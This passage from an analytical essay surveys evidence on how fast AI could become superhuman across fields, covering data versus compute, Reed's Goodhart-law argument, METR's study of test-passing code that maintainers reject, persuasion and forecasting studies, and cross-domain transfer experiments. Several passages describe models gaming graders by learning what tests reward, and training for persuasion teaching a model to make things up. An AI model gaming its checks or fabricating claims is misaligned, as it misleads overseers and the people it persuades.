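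Patel and Jerry Han, a college student, tested how much progress comes from data. Their experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. In the largest of these small training runs, better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. This supports Millidge's claim about data in pretraining, at least for small models. Larger models may gain less from careful selection because they have more room for mediocre text. The experiment gives much less support to the claim that each field needs paid specialists, because nearly all the newer collections were better selections of internet text and the experiment did not test material written by experts.

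Greenblatt gives more credit to better methods and AI labour than to extra experts. He guessed on the Dwarkesh Podcast that cutting expert data to a quarter, which would undo its last two doublings, would not make a huge difference. He accepts that human labour matters, but thinks AI is good at building environments once somebody has a reasonable idea of what they should contain.

Published figures roughly fit his estimate that companies spend ten or twenty times as much on computing as on data. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The comparison is loose because OpenAI is the larger company.

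Patel pointed instead to the price of Mechanize. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) relayed a report that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, or over $40 million per employee. *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (IT之家, 2026) reported that Google had completed the hiring deal by September. Greenblatt replied that if prices are a guide to what drives progress, computing must matter far more. Google also wanted to catch up in programming, already the most heavily trained field, so the price is poor evidence about what a neglected field would need.

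Settling the dispute would require knowing how much progress an extra million dollars of data brings compared with an extra million of computing. Patel thinks companies spend less on data partly because they find it harder to scale up. The suppliers support him. One founder said that finding experts isn't very hard but managing them and controlling quality is, and another said this difficulty kept the firm from earning more. Data could therefore hold progress back even at a twentieth of the budget. But automated researchers might do much of the management and quality control.

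### "Differential automation"

*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) accepts that developers now improve AI one skill at a time, but predicts that they will finish quickly. The short essay appeared in AI researcher Daniel Paleka's shortform on the forum LessWrong, a space for a user's own brief notes, so he is presumably the author.

The essay divides the history of AI into three phases. At first, developers trained each system on a dataset for a particular task, or wrote code for that task. From about 2019 to 2023, they trained ever larger models on broad internet data, and abilities improved generally without developers targeting each one. Since then, developers have again targeted particular abilities, with carefully chosen data and training environments. Reed sees a similar change in Zhengdong Wang's remark that bigger models used to bring many new capabilities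 at once, but developers now have to work to get each one.

The author argues that every serious competitor is trying to automate AI research, and trains models in other skills mainly to earn or raise money. Since companies would have taken any easy gains in AI research, a delay in automating it probably reflects real difficulty, while a delay in teaching or fiction might only reflect neglect. The author expects public models to spend a year or two performing well below their potential at work unrelated to AI research. Companies would turn to that work after automating their own work, and a teacher would then see more abrupt progress than an AI researcher had.

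If this is right, a list of jobs that AI does badly today is weak evidence for a long tail, because nobody has seriously tried to train it for many of them. Training it for these jobs could still be slow. The author thinks the remaining capabilities are more specialised and less related to one another than those that improved between 2019 and 2023, which implies that many of them will need separate work. The essay doesn't estimate how long this would take. The author expects reinforcement learning to carry over "somewhat further" after a breakthrough like GPT-3, though with smaller side benefits than pretraining brought.

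### Training for thousands of fields at once

Automated researchers could do this separate work in parallel. Suppose there are *D* neglected fields and each needs *w* weeks of building work. If *L* automated workers share the work, and the slowest field adds a wait of *s* weeks that extra workers can't shorten, the whole job takes roughly

*T* = *Dw*/*L* + *s*

At Mechanize's pace of one task a week, building 1,000 tasks for each of 1,000 fields would take a million weeks of work. A hundred thousand AI copies working at human speed could do it in ten weeks, and a million copies could do it in one. If there were twice as many neglected fields, the company could run twice as many copies, which would raise the cost but barely add to the time. This is probably the best answer to Millidge's worry about covering every skill.

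The cost need not be prohibitive either. At Mechanize's figure of $2,400 of computing power per task, training on a thousand tasks in each of a thousand fields would cost $2.4 billion, about an eighth of OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026. Covering ten thousand fields would cost $24 billion, which exceeds that projected spending. These totals exclude the computing power used by the copies that build the tasks. The real cost could be very different, because a thousand tasks per field is only an illustration and Mechanize's figure comes from software work.

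A company might also prefer to use its computing power to speed up AI research further. Neglected fields could then stay neglected for a while after automated researchers became able to train AI for them. That would delay useful products, but not necessarily top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), because the test for TED-AI allows three months of preparation. A field that an AI could master in that time would not keep it from passing, even if no company had trained AI for that field.

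A more serious assumption is that automated researchers can recognise good work in trades they don't understand. A speaker in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* says that "only humans can measure the frontier in most domains". A model has great difficulty finding its own mistakes in a slide deck, he says. The environment industry has an interest in this being true, but Reed gives a reason to take it seriously. Human software maintainers, he reports, would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark. If graders miss that much in programming, they may miss more in museum cataloguing. One researcher also told Barber and Denain that many website replicas are buggy and useless because their makers generate them carelessly with AI.

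Automated researchers could hire human experts to write rubrics and compare results. Experts in different fields, such as Portuguese tax and museum cataloguing, could also work in parallel. Wei emphasises that judging work is often easier than doing it. Recruiting and supervising people in thousands of trades would be a huge undertaking, but AI could do much of the administration. Help would be hardest to get in fields with few experts, such as Tlingit, or where employers won't let experts share their work.

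The equation also treats each field's workload as fixed. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the tasks in a training set should share skills. If training in one field makes the next easier, *w* falls as developers add fields. If training for thousands of unrelated jobs makes a model worse at some of them, developers may need several specialist models or more training. Mechanize expected future tasks to need whole teams of engineers, so *w* may also rise as models improve. Going from matching a field's best experts to surpassing them could be the most expensive step, because a grader built on experts' judgements has to recognise work better than the experts' own.

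Extra workers help least with repeatedly repairing graders and tasks. Suppose a field needs twenty rounds of repairs, one after another. If each attempt and its review take a day, the work takes less than three weeks. If an expert needs a week to judge each attempt, the twenty rounds take about five months, which still fits the single-problem view's forecast of a year or two. But if each round has to wait six months for a real-world result, they take ten years, however many automated researchers work on them.

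## Domains where success can only be judged in the real world

In some fields, there may be no substitute for waiting. A lobbyist learns whether an argument worked when the legislator votes. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, his essay of May 2026, Reed argues that most valuable work is like this, so automated researchers confined to a data centre could not produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. His argument has five steps:

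1. Nobody, human or AI, gets good at most things without practising them.
2. For most work, AI companies have text about the task but no record of people doing it.
3. Better data efficiency can't fix this where the relevant data don't exist at all.
4. Simulation can't fix it either, because automated researchers couldn't recognise success at work they don't yet understand and don't know how people and markets would respond.
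5. AI therefore has to do a job in the real economy before it can become superhuman at it.

Reed doesn't claim that superintelligence is impossible, and he warns readers that he makes bombastic claims, some of which are partly guesses. If he is right, though, how quickly firms adopt AI would help determine how soon it can do their work, so this dispute is partly about adoption.

### Practice and missing records

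Reed argues that skill needs practice, citing the unevenness of current AI. Language models can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam, but they are far from able to work as lawyers and still lose at noughts and crosses. He thinks models become good at whatever their training lets them practise, and he sees no reason for that to change once AI can do AI research. He also argues that if reinforcement learning built broad skill, companies would have demonstrated it by now. This last inference is shaky because outsiders can't see the training data, so they can rarely tell whether a model practised a skill or acquired it through transfer.

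Reed argues that AI owes much of its programming skill to the code people have put online. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, reaching today's level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other kinds of work are now where programming would be without that code. Learning to predict every word of a Robert Caro biography would not be enough to teach a model how to become president. Reed also doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

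Reed is right that a thousandfold gain in data efficiency is worthless to a learner with no data, but few trades have no data at all. Books on negotiation contain some information about how to negotiate, and firms hold emails, recorded calls and sales histories that AI companies lack mainly because the owners keep them private. Reed partly accepts this. He thinks that organisations with such data have far more power than they realise, and that an AI company could build its own factories and have the workers wear cameras, though he expects this to be slow and expensive. In many fields, then, data are expensive rather than nonexistent, and data efficiency matters a great deal when data are expensive. The drone example is harder to answer, because nobody knows how a new design will perform at the front until somebody flies it there.

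### Goodhart's law

Reed takes his title from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A school that teaches only what is in the exam can raise its marks without its pupils learning more. Automated researchers could mislead themselves in the same way if they judged each new model by tests they had written.

A simple calculation shows how. Suppose they build 1,000 versions of a model and keep the one that scores highest on a test of business judgement. Let the score be

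*S* = *Q* + *E*

where *Q* is real ability and *E* is the test's error, which includes luck and anything the test rewards by mistake. If *Q* and *E* are independent, average zero and follow normal curves with variances *σ*²_Q and *σ*²_E, the expected ability of a version that scores *S* is

*S* × *σ*²_Q / (*σ*²_Q + *σ*²_E)

If measurement error varies as much as real ability does, half of the winner's lead is error. The best of 1,000 versions would score about 4.6 standard deviations of real ability above the average but would really be about 2.3 above it, so the researchers would have made half as much progress as they thought.

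Training can do more damage than selection because it can increase the error. If graders like confident plans full of figures, a model can learn to write them without learning anything about business. Its score then keeps rising after its real ability has stopped improving. Reed asks how a future Claude 8 could tell from a become-president test whether it had made Claude 9 better at becoming president. He says, crediting the blogger Scott Alexander, that the only useful test of an AI's skill at running restaurants would be to have it open and run one.

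### Code that passes the tests and still gets rejected

Reed's main evidence is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study of programming, where one would expect tests to work best. SWE-bench Verified gives models real problems from open-source software projects and runs automatic tests on their solutions. METR had four maintainers of three of those projects review 296 AI-written changes, almost as they would review any proposed change. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

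Maintainers also disagree with one another, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this correction, models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem.

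This is good evidence that a test can overstate ability, but weaker evidence for Reed's further claim that scores can rise without more code being fit to use. The maintainers accepted more changes from later models. Their acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but METR calls this evidence weak. When METR counted only models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to about 4 points, well within the margin of error. The newest model in the study dates from autumn 2025. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the faults and doesn't claim to have found a basic limit on what AI can do.

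Tests can also be too strict. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI reports checking 27.6% of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers often write such tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works equally well. METR found this fault in only one of the 27 problems it examined, but OpenAI had deliberately looked where faulty tests were most likely. Training on such tests would reward models for guessing what the original programmer did.

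Holding some tests back from training, as Greenblatt proposes, would expose this kind of error. In the calculation above, the winning model would score only about 2.3 on a second test with independent errors, showing researchers that they had overestimated it. This works as long as the two tests have different faults. If the same AI system wrote both, both might reward confident plans. A held-back test also becomes less reliable when researchers repeatedly use it to choose the best model, because they are then selecting models for their scores on that test too. OpenAI reports that models can learn a public benchmark's solutions in training, which makes the test unreliable even if nobody intends it.

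However, OpenAI notes that flaws in tests are easier to find now than they were recently. Automated researchers could presumably find more of them, but they would still need an outside standard of good work. In METR's study, four people who knew the projects provided that standard. Such people are easy to find for programming and can give a verdict the same day, but nobody can confidently judge a five-year business strategy that quickly.

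### How people and markets respond

Reed's second objection to simulation, which he calls more fundamental and more speculative, draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek. Millions of people reveal what they want through what they buy, use and ignore, and Reed argues that this information doesn't exist anywhere until they do so. He concludes that a simulator inside a data centre can't reproduce it, however intelligent it is. He compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players make it useless within about five minutes.

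But human experts can't see people's future choices either. An entrepreneur launching a product has to guess what customers will want, and an AI needs only to guess better. Reed's objection therefore rules out perfect prediction, which superhuman performance doesn't require. The best entrepreneurs do have long experience of being wrong about customers, so the objection is largely about whether AI can match that experience by other means. Persuasion and forecasting also depend on how people will respond or how events will turn out, and AI has recently overtaken skilled humans in some versions of each.

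*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues by vote, averaged eight hours of paid research on them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political. The AI models moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

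The AI also beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Half of them had held about 10,000 or more such conversations, so practice alone didn't give them an advantage, though they may have had little practice at persuading people by text. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, compared with 21.3 pence for the AI.

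The AI won mainly by giving people more information. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received coaching by then. AI can therefore surpass experts at a job by matching their skill and working much faster. Reed's argument leaves out this possibility because it assumes that only practice can produce superhuman performance.

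Persuading strangers by text gives quick feedback, though, because a lab can measure a change of opinion as soon as the conversation ends. Participants earned about £12 an hour and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so each one cost about £2.80 in participants' time. At that price, an AI could practise on 100,000 conversations with real people for £280,000, a trivial sum for an AI company. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to rely on information because earlier experiments on people had found that this worked best. Their results are therefore evidence that AI can persuade better than experts without first spreading through the economy, but not that it can do so without anyone experimenting on people.

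The study doesn't test many of the cases Reed has in mind. The persuaders and their audience were strangers, and only an opinion or a pound was at stake. A minister negotiating with a foreign government faces one counterpart, who has their own interests and knows the minister's record, and nobody can hold 100,000 trial conversations with that person.

### What the forecasting win adds

In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that AI models were still behind its professional forecasters and might overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, in which hundreds of entrants forecast things like oil prices and disease outbreaks over about four months. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates that he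 spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

The best human forecasters may not have entered the tournaments that AI won. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that these wins are closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head contests. But the Forecasting Research Institute also found in July that AI was roughly level with skilled humans on the institute's own benchmark. AI's advantage appears to come from reading and analysing far more than a person can. The same forecaster says an AI can do a week of their work in half an hour.

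Forecasts have to be judged against real-world events, but developers already have a large archive of past events to use. Reed is right that the world had to produce these outcomes, but it did so before anybody trained the AI. Developers can give an AI only the information available before a past event, ask it for a forecast and compare the answer with what happened. They can then change its instructions and run the same question again as often as they like. This wouldn't work with a person, who couldn't forget the outcome. New questions then provide a clean test, because their answers don't exist yet when the AI makes its forecast.

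The archive is much less useful for learning to make decisions. It records what happened after a company raised its prices, but not what would have happened if the company had left them alone. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses a related gap in conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens, such as a market crash if a certain party wins an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers there expect gradual improvement and still thought the AI systems were worse than top human forecasters. Managers and diplomats need conditional forecasts, and often need to know what their own actions would cause. So AI forecasting is weak roughly where Reed's argument implies it would be, although that older test is limited evidence about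 the latest models.

### Whether the outside world sets a speed limit

Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, discussed a similar argument in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025. Narayanan thinks AI will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations. In Cotra's summary, this would slow progress because developers have to wait for the data and people may not want to be test subjects for a system that still has faults. Narayanan added that the harm from mistakes matters as well as the scarcity of data. A tool that writes research reports can be useful despite errors because the reader can ignore them, but an agent that books the wrong flight has already spent the money.

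Cotra asked what would follow if skills learned in games, code and simulations carried over to work that can only be judged in the real world. She suggested, for example, that ten million practice runs on video games might cut the real-world examples needed to learn law from ten million to 10,000. Narayanan agreed that transfer this strong would count against his view. He said the most convincing evidence would be a real-world ability developed wholly or mostly in a lab, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.

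Cotra's numbers suggest the speed limit could be loose. If 1,000 business customers each supplied ten examples at the same time, and each example took three months to produce a result, the developer would have 10,000 examples in three months. Gathering ten million would require either a million customers or a very long wait. Both of them could therefore be right that AI needs experience in real organisations, and still disagree about whether this delays it by months or by decades.

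Narayanan doubts that some of these abilities even make sense. Running a company successfully requires an advantage over rivals, he says, and an AI can't have one if every rival uses a copy of it. Cotra and Narayanan agreed that companies will compete with AI's help and that this will keep raising the standard. But to judge whether AI is superhuman, we can keep comparing it with the best human managers working without AI. If it would outcompete them, it is better than they are, even if it makes no extra profit against other AIs. A related but stronger point, which Reed takes from Herbie Bradley, is that the remaining work changes as AI takes over some tasks, so data collected beforehand may describe a job that no longer exists.

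In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 forecasters reply to Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor. They predict that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. This reply works against limits that come from a lack of intelligence, but it doesn't explain how faster AI research would obtain experience that only other people can supply, which is the point in dispute. The two camps later described their shared views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, but they still disagree about whether progress will accelerate rapidly once AI automates AI research.

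### Small amounts of real-world experience

AI companies are in contact with the wider economy, unlike the data centre Reed writes about, which is largely cut off from it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt said that developers can do some training on real-world results even where they can't build a good practice environment, and can collect those results more often as progress speeds up. A company could train a model on its past sales calls once it knew which customers had bought something, just as Greenblatt would train automated researchers on their own past experiments.

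Trials of a few days, as Greenblatt proposes, could correctly rank an AI above human persuaders but miss how much its effect later fades. In the persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In the charity experiment, the AI's advantage over the canvassers was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

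A company that trained a model to maximise the immediate change would be relying on a measure that is likely to become less reliable once it is a target (Goodhart's law). Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, so the training might also teach the model to make things up. Slower measurements would catch some of this, but the company would get fewer rounds of improvement each year.

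Long-horizon learning is another way to gain the experience. Reed doubts that researchers could perfect it inside a data centre, but he concludes only that AI must do the work before it becomes superhuman. A fast learner used by thousands of firms at once would meet that condition, and might need only a few months in a field where results come within days. Reed doesn't estimate how long deployment would take in each field. His argument supports a lag of years only if results arrive slowly, cases are few, or people won't let an AI try.

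Those conditions hold for some work. Governments rarely negotiate major treaties, and boards won't let an untested system decide on a merger just so it can learn. Customer service and most advertising have none of these problems. Jobs such as editing Patel's podcast fall in between, because he can judge a cut the same afternoon but only a few cuts are made for his taste each month. Reed's argument is therefore much stronger as an explanation of why a limited group of fields might lag than as evidence that most computer-based work will.

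### If AI excels only at research and engineering

Greenblatt's fallback argument still applies if AI remains mediocre at politics and business. It requires AI to be extremely good at designing chips and robots, building chip factories, running other factories and improving AI itself. AI could then direct the construction of far more computing power and industrial capacity, which he calls an industrial explosion. He thinks this would also be dangerous, because people might not understand much of the research behind the new economy.

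Patel restated the idea using the example of someone who wanted to transform the eighteenth century. That person could learn to navigate Parliament or start building steamships, telegraphs and Maxim guns, and anyone who could build those wouldn't need to be especially good at winning over the king.

Reed's argument also applies to engineering. He doubts that a future model could design a better drone from start to finish without hearing from soldiers or seeing its first prototypes crash. Chip factories and robots also need physical trials, which take time however fast the designers think. But a crashed prototype is much clearer feedback than a failed negotiation, and engineers can usually build another and try again. Greenblatt's claim is therefore plausible even if Reed is largely right about politics and management, though physical trials would slow the industrial explosion.

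Greenblatt's claim is about how much the lagging fields matter. A forecaster who accepts it has less reason to care about the date of ASI, but no reason to expect AI to master those fields, and so reach ASI, any earlier. Superhuman engineers could build a thousand new factories without learning how a particular senator would respond to an offer. Greenblatt's list of their tasks includes developing AI for new fields "with whatever data is available", but a few fields may have very little.

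## Evidence on whether skills transfer between domains

A field with little data of its own could still improve if AI carried skills over to it from other fields. To measure this, researchers train a model on some domains, hold others out, and test the model on the held-out domains before and after. Let *g*(*s*→*t*) be the change in a model's score on domain *t* after training on domain *s*. A useful summary is

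*R* = *g*(*s*→*t*) / *g*(*t*→*t*)

which compares the gain from training elsewhere with the gain from training on the domain itself. If practice at programming adds 4 points to a model's score in contract law, and the same amount of practice at contract law adds 20, *R* is 20%. With *R* near 1 everywhere, developers could neglect most fields at no great cost. With *R* near zero, each field would need training of its own.

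New models often beat their predecessors in dozens of fields at once, but that is not evidence of transfer if the developer trained on all those fields. Since companies keep their training data private, the best evidence comes from experiments on open models.

Even these experiments can mislead, because a model's mathematics can improve after training on another subject without that subject having taught it any mathematics. Earlier studies found that some models get better at mathematics when they are rewarded at random during training. The effect is especially strong in Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open models, which most of the experiments below use.

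### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that other teams had tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields. Training method was the best predictor of transfer, so the team trained two versions of the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same mathematics problems. They trained one by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer, and the other to imitate a stronger model's written solutions.

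| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
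| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Imitation damaged several abilities unrelated to mathematics, while reinforcement learning preserved or improved all of them. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal workings and word choices much less than imitation did, which may be why it did less harm.

How much it helped is less clear. The team divides the average proportional gain on other tests by that in mathematics, and reports a ratio of about 80% for the four other reasoning tests. But most of this comes from the planning test, where the score rose sixfold, and the ratio calculated from the printed scores without that test is about 15%. The model's starting score of 10.7 on the planning test may be partly due to answering in the wrong format, and both training methods raised it by a similar amount. The gain was 2.6 points on the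 medical questions and under one point on following instructions.

### Six kinds of reasoning

In a broader experiment from the same summer, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) also varied the training domain. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, they built Guru, a set of 92,000 automatically checkable problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. The simulation problems ask a model to work out what a program will do without running it. Using 3,000 problems from each domain, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on one domain at a time, then on all six together.

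Training on other domains made models better at mathematics, programming and science, but they improved little at logic, simulation and table tasks unless they practised them directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already covered the first three domains extensively, so practice in almost any domain brought that knowledge out, while the other three required the models to learn something new. If this explanation is correct, transfer is weakest for subjects that are rare on the internet, which are often the ones developers neglect.

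The clearest case is the zebra puzzle, in which a list of clues determines who lives in which house. After training on the full Guru set, which includes such puzzles, the two models scored 39% and 45%. Models that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics, starting from the same base models, scored around 1%, and the larger ones did no better than the smaller ones. The teams' training methods differed in other ways, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

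Training on other domains also raised scores on easy programming and mathematics tests much more than on the hardest tests in the same subjects. Transfer may therefore help a model become competent more than it helps it become an expert, and ASI requires a model to surpass experts.

Training on all six domains together worked about as well for each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better, which favours the single-problem view. If this held for thousands of domains, automated researchers could cover them all in one model. But broad training didn't clearly help the smaller model on tests outside the six domains. That model scored 36% on an instruction-following test, while the three models it was compared with scored between 33% and 40%.

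### What newer experiments add

Experiments in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) confirm that transfer between two domains depends on which one the model is trained on. The paper calculates the minimum accuracy that statistical theory guarantees after training on one domain and testing on another. Training on mathematics raised this minimum in every other domain, by as much as 25.9 points for general reasoning. Training on database queries lowered it by 4 points for mathematics, and no other domain helped much with database queries. Mathematics was also the hardest domain to improve by training on other domains, whereas in the Guru experiments it improved easily. The pattern of transfer evidently depends on the model and the tests, so neither study settles which domains help which.

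Developers could use these differences. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes choosing the next training domain partly by how much it is likely to help the others. Its method estimates this from how training on each domain would change the model's weights.

All the domains discussed so far have answers that a program or another model can check against a reference. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared training on such problems with training on open-ended conversation. For conversation, they used a reward model, a second network trained on human choices to predict which replies people will prefer. Each main run trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 prompts.

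Mathematics practice raised the model's score on a programming test from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the prompts contained almost no programming. Conversation practice raised it to 82.3%. On a mathematics test, the model's score rose from 71.6% to 79.2% with conversation practice and to 79.8% with mathematics practice, so *R*, the first gain as a share of the second, was about 93%.

Transfer from mathematics to conversation was weaker. On AlpacaEval, which scores open-ended replies by how often a judge prefers them to another system's, mathematics practice raised the model's score from 4.3% to 29.9%, while conversation practice raised it to 61.2%. That makes *R* about 45%. Another team's model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, reached only 30.3%, so more practice of that sort did not make up for the lack of training that rewards good conversation.

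Yin and colleagues used language models as judges. Also, holding a pleasant conversation is much easier than writing an excellent essay. In mathematics and programming, 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gain, which suggests that the training mainly brought out abilities the model already had. The gains in conversation, however, kept growing as the researchers added prompts.

Transfer is smaller when a model has to act over many steps. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model in one of five simulated environments (an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, household chores and a grid world) and tested it in all five. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training raised the score in the environment it was trained in by 15 to 65 points. The average change in the other four ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7.

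Averaged over every pairing, training in an environment raised the score there by about 41 points, while training in a different one raised it by about 3.4, so *R* was only 8%. A model less than half the size gave almost the same result. Training sometimes lowered scores in other environments. For example, practice in the grid world cut the larger model's shopping score from 29 to 10. Skills did carry over well between tasks in the same environment. Practice on easy shopping tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17 to 78.

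Besides requiring different knowledge, the environments differ in what the model sees and which commands it can give. A more capable model might have no difficulty with unfamiliar commands. Xi and colleagues also trained models in one environment after another. The models improved in each new environment and forgot little of what they had learned in earlier ones. A developer could therefore add neglected fields one at a time.

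### Larger models and broader training

In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, the 357-billion-parameter GLM 4.6, on 1,000 tasks in the customer-support department of a fictional computer-parts shop. Its success rate on new tasks at the same shop rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. On tests outside the shop, it gained 7.4 points in another simulated retail service, 6.8 points on tasks across 32 software applications, and 4.5 points at giving several software commands at once.

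These gains are large compared with the 11.4-point gain at the shop itself. But one of the outside tests also covers retail customer service, and all three involve using software tools. The 6.8-point gain amounts to about seven tasks out of 108. The team works for Surge AI, which sells training environments and so benefits if customers believe these environments teach general skills.

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tested whether broad or narrow practice transfers better. Reinforcement learning on a wide range of artificial tasks, such as planning a trip with tools for looking up trains, restaurants and weather, substantially improved the model's results on three tests that used tools it had never practised with. A related version, whose reinforcement learning covered only programming and search, did no better on these tests than the model had before reinforcement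 learning. The two versions were not perfectly matched, so the difference in practice may not explain the whole gap.

This experiment is probably the most relevant to the dispute, because AI companies train their models on programming more than on anything else and programming is a large part of AI research. It counts against the idea that a system that masters AI research will already have most other skills. It is more favorable to the idea that automated researchers will build the missing skills, since AI generated the broad set of tasks. The model that DeepSeek used to generate the tasks succeeded only 12% of the time on a sample of 50. An AI can therefore write useful exercises that it usually fails, at least where a program can check the answer.

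Training agents in a wider variety of environments seems to help more than adding data from the same ones. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares adding environments, adding tasks within an environment and adding attempts at the same tasks. New environments had the largest effect in all 21 settings. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the fitted exponents were 0.38, 0.24 and 0.10 respectively. If error falls as a power of the amount of data, doubling the number of environments cuts error by about 23%, doubling the tasks by 15% and doubling the attempts by 7%.

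The 2026 work makes transfer look somewhat more achievable than the 2025 work did for developers who train on many different things. It doesn't show that larger models transfer better from the same narrow training. Where a study trained two sizes of model in the same way, both showed a similar pattern of transfer. All the models studied are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so transfer in those systems could be much stronger.

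An AI company could test this by excluding a whole occupation, such as insurance claims handling, from all training after pretraining, then comparing that model with a version that had practised the occupation. It could also measure how quickly the first model caught up once it began to practise. The experiments above mostly measure how well a model does in a new domain without practice there, and a model with low *R* might still learn quickly.

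### The common factor in benchmark scores

Finished models offer a different kind of evidence. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, and the Epoch Capabilities Index summarises this pattern in a single number per model. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles the one that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. It gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*, chosen so that the predicted scores come as close as possible to the real ones:

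score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*ᵦ(*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ)))

Suppose a model has a capability of 150, and two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 170, both with a steepness of 0.1. The model should score about 73% on the first and 12% on the second. Because the index places old and new benchmarks on one scale, researchers can use it to compare models released years apart, even when the newer models have little room left to improve on the older benchmarks.

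The predictions fit well, but a good fit doesn't rule out a long tail of domains. If every AI model were bad at editing video, the method would give the editing benchmark a high difficulty and still fit the scores. The formula doesn't include human performance, so a high difficulty could mean that a benchmark is hard for everyone or only for AI.

Epoch AI also measured how similarly different benchmarks rank the models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

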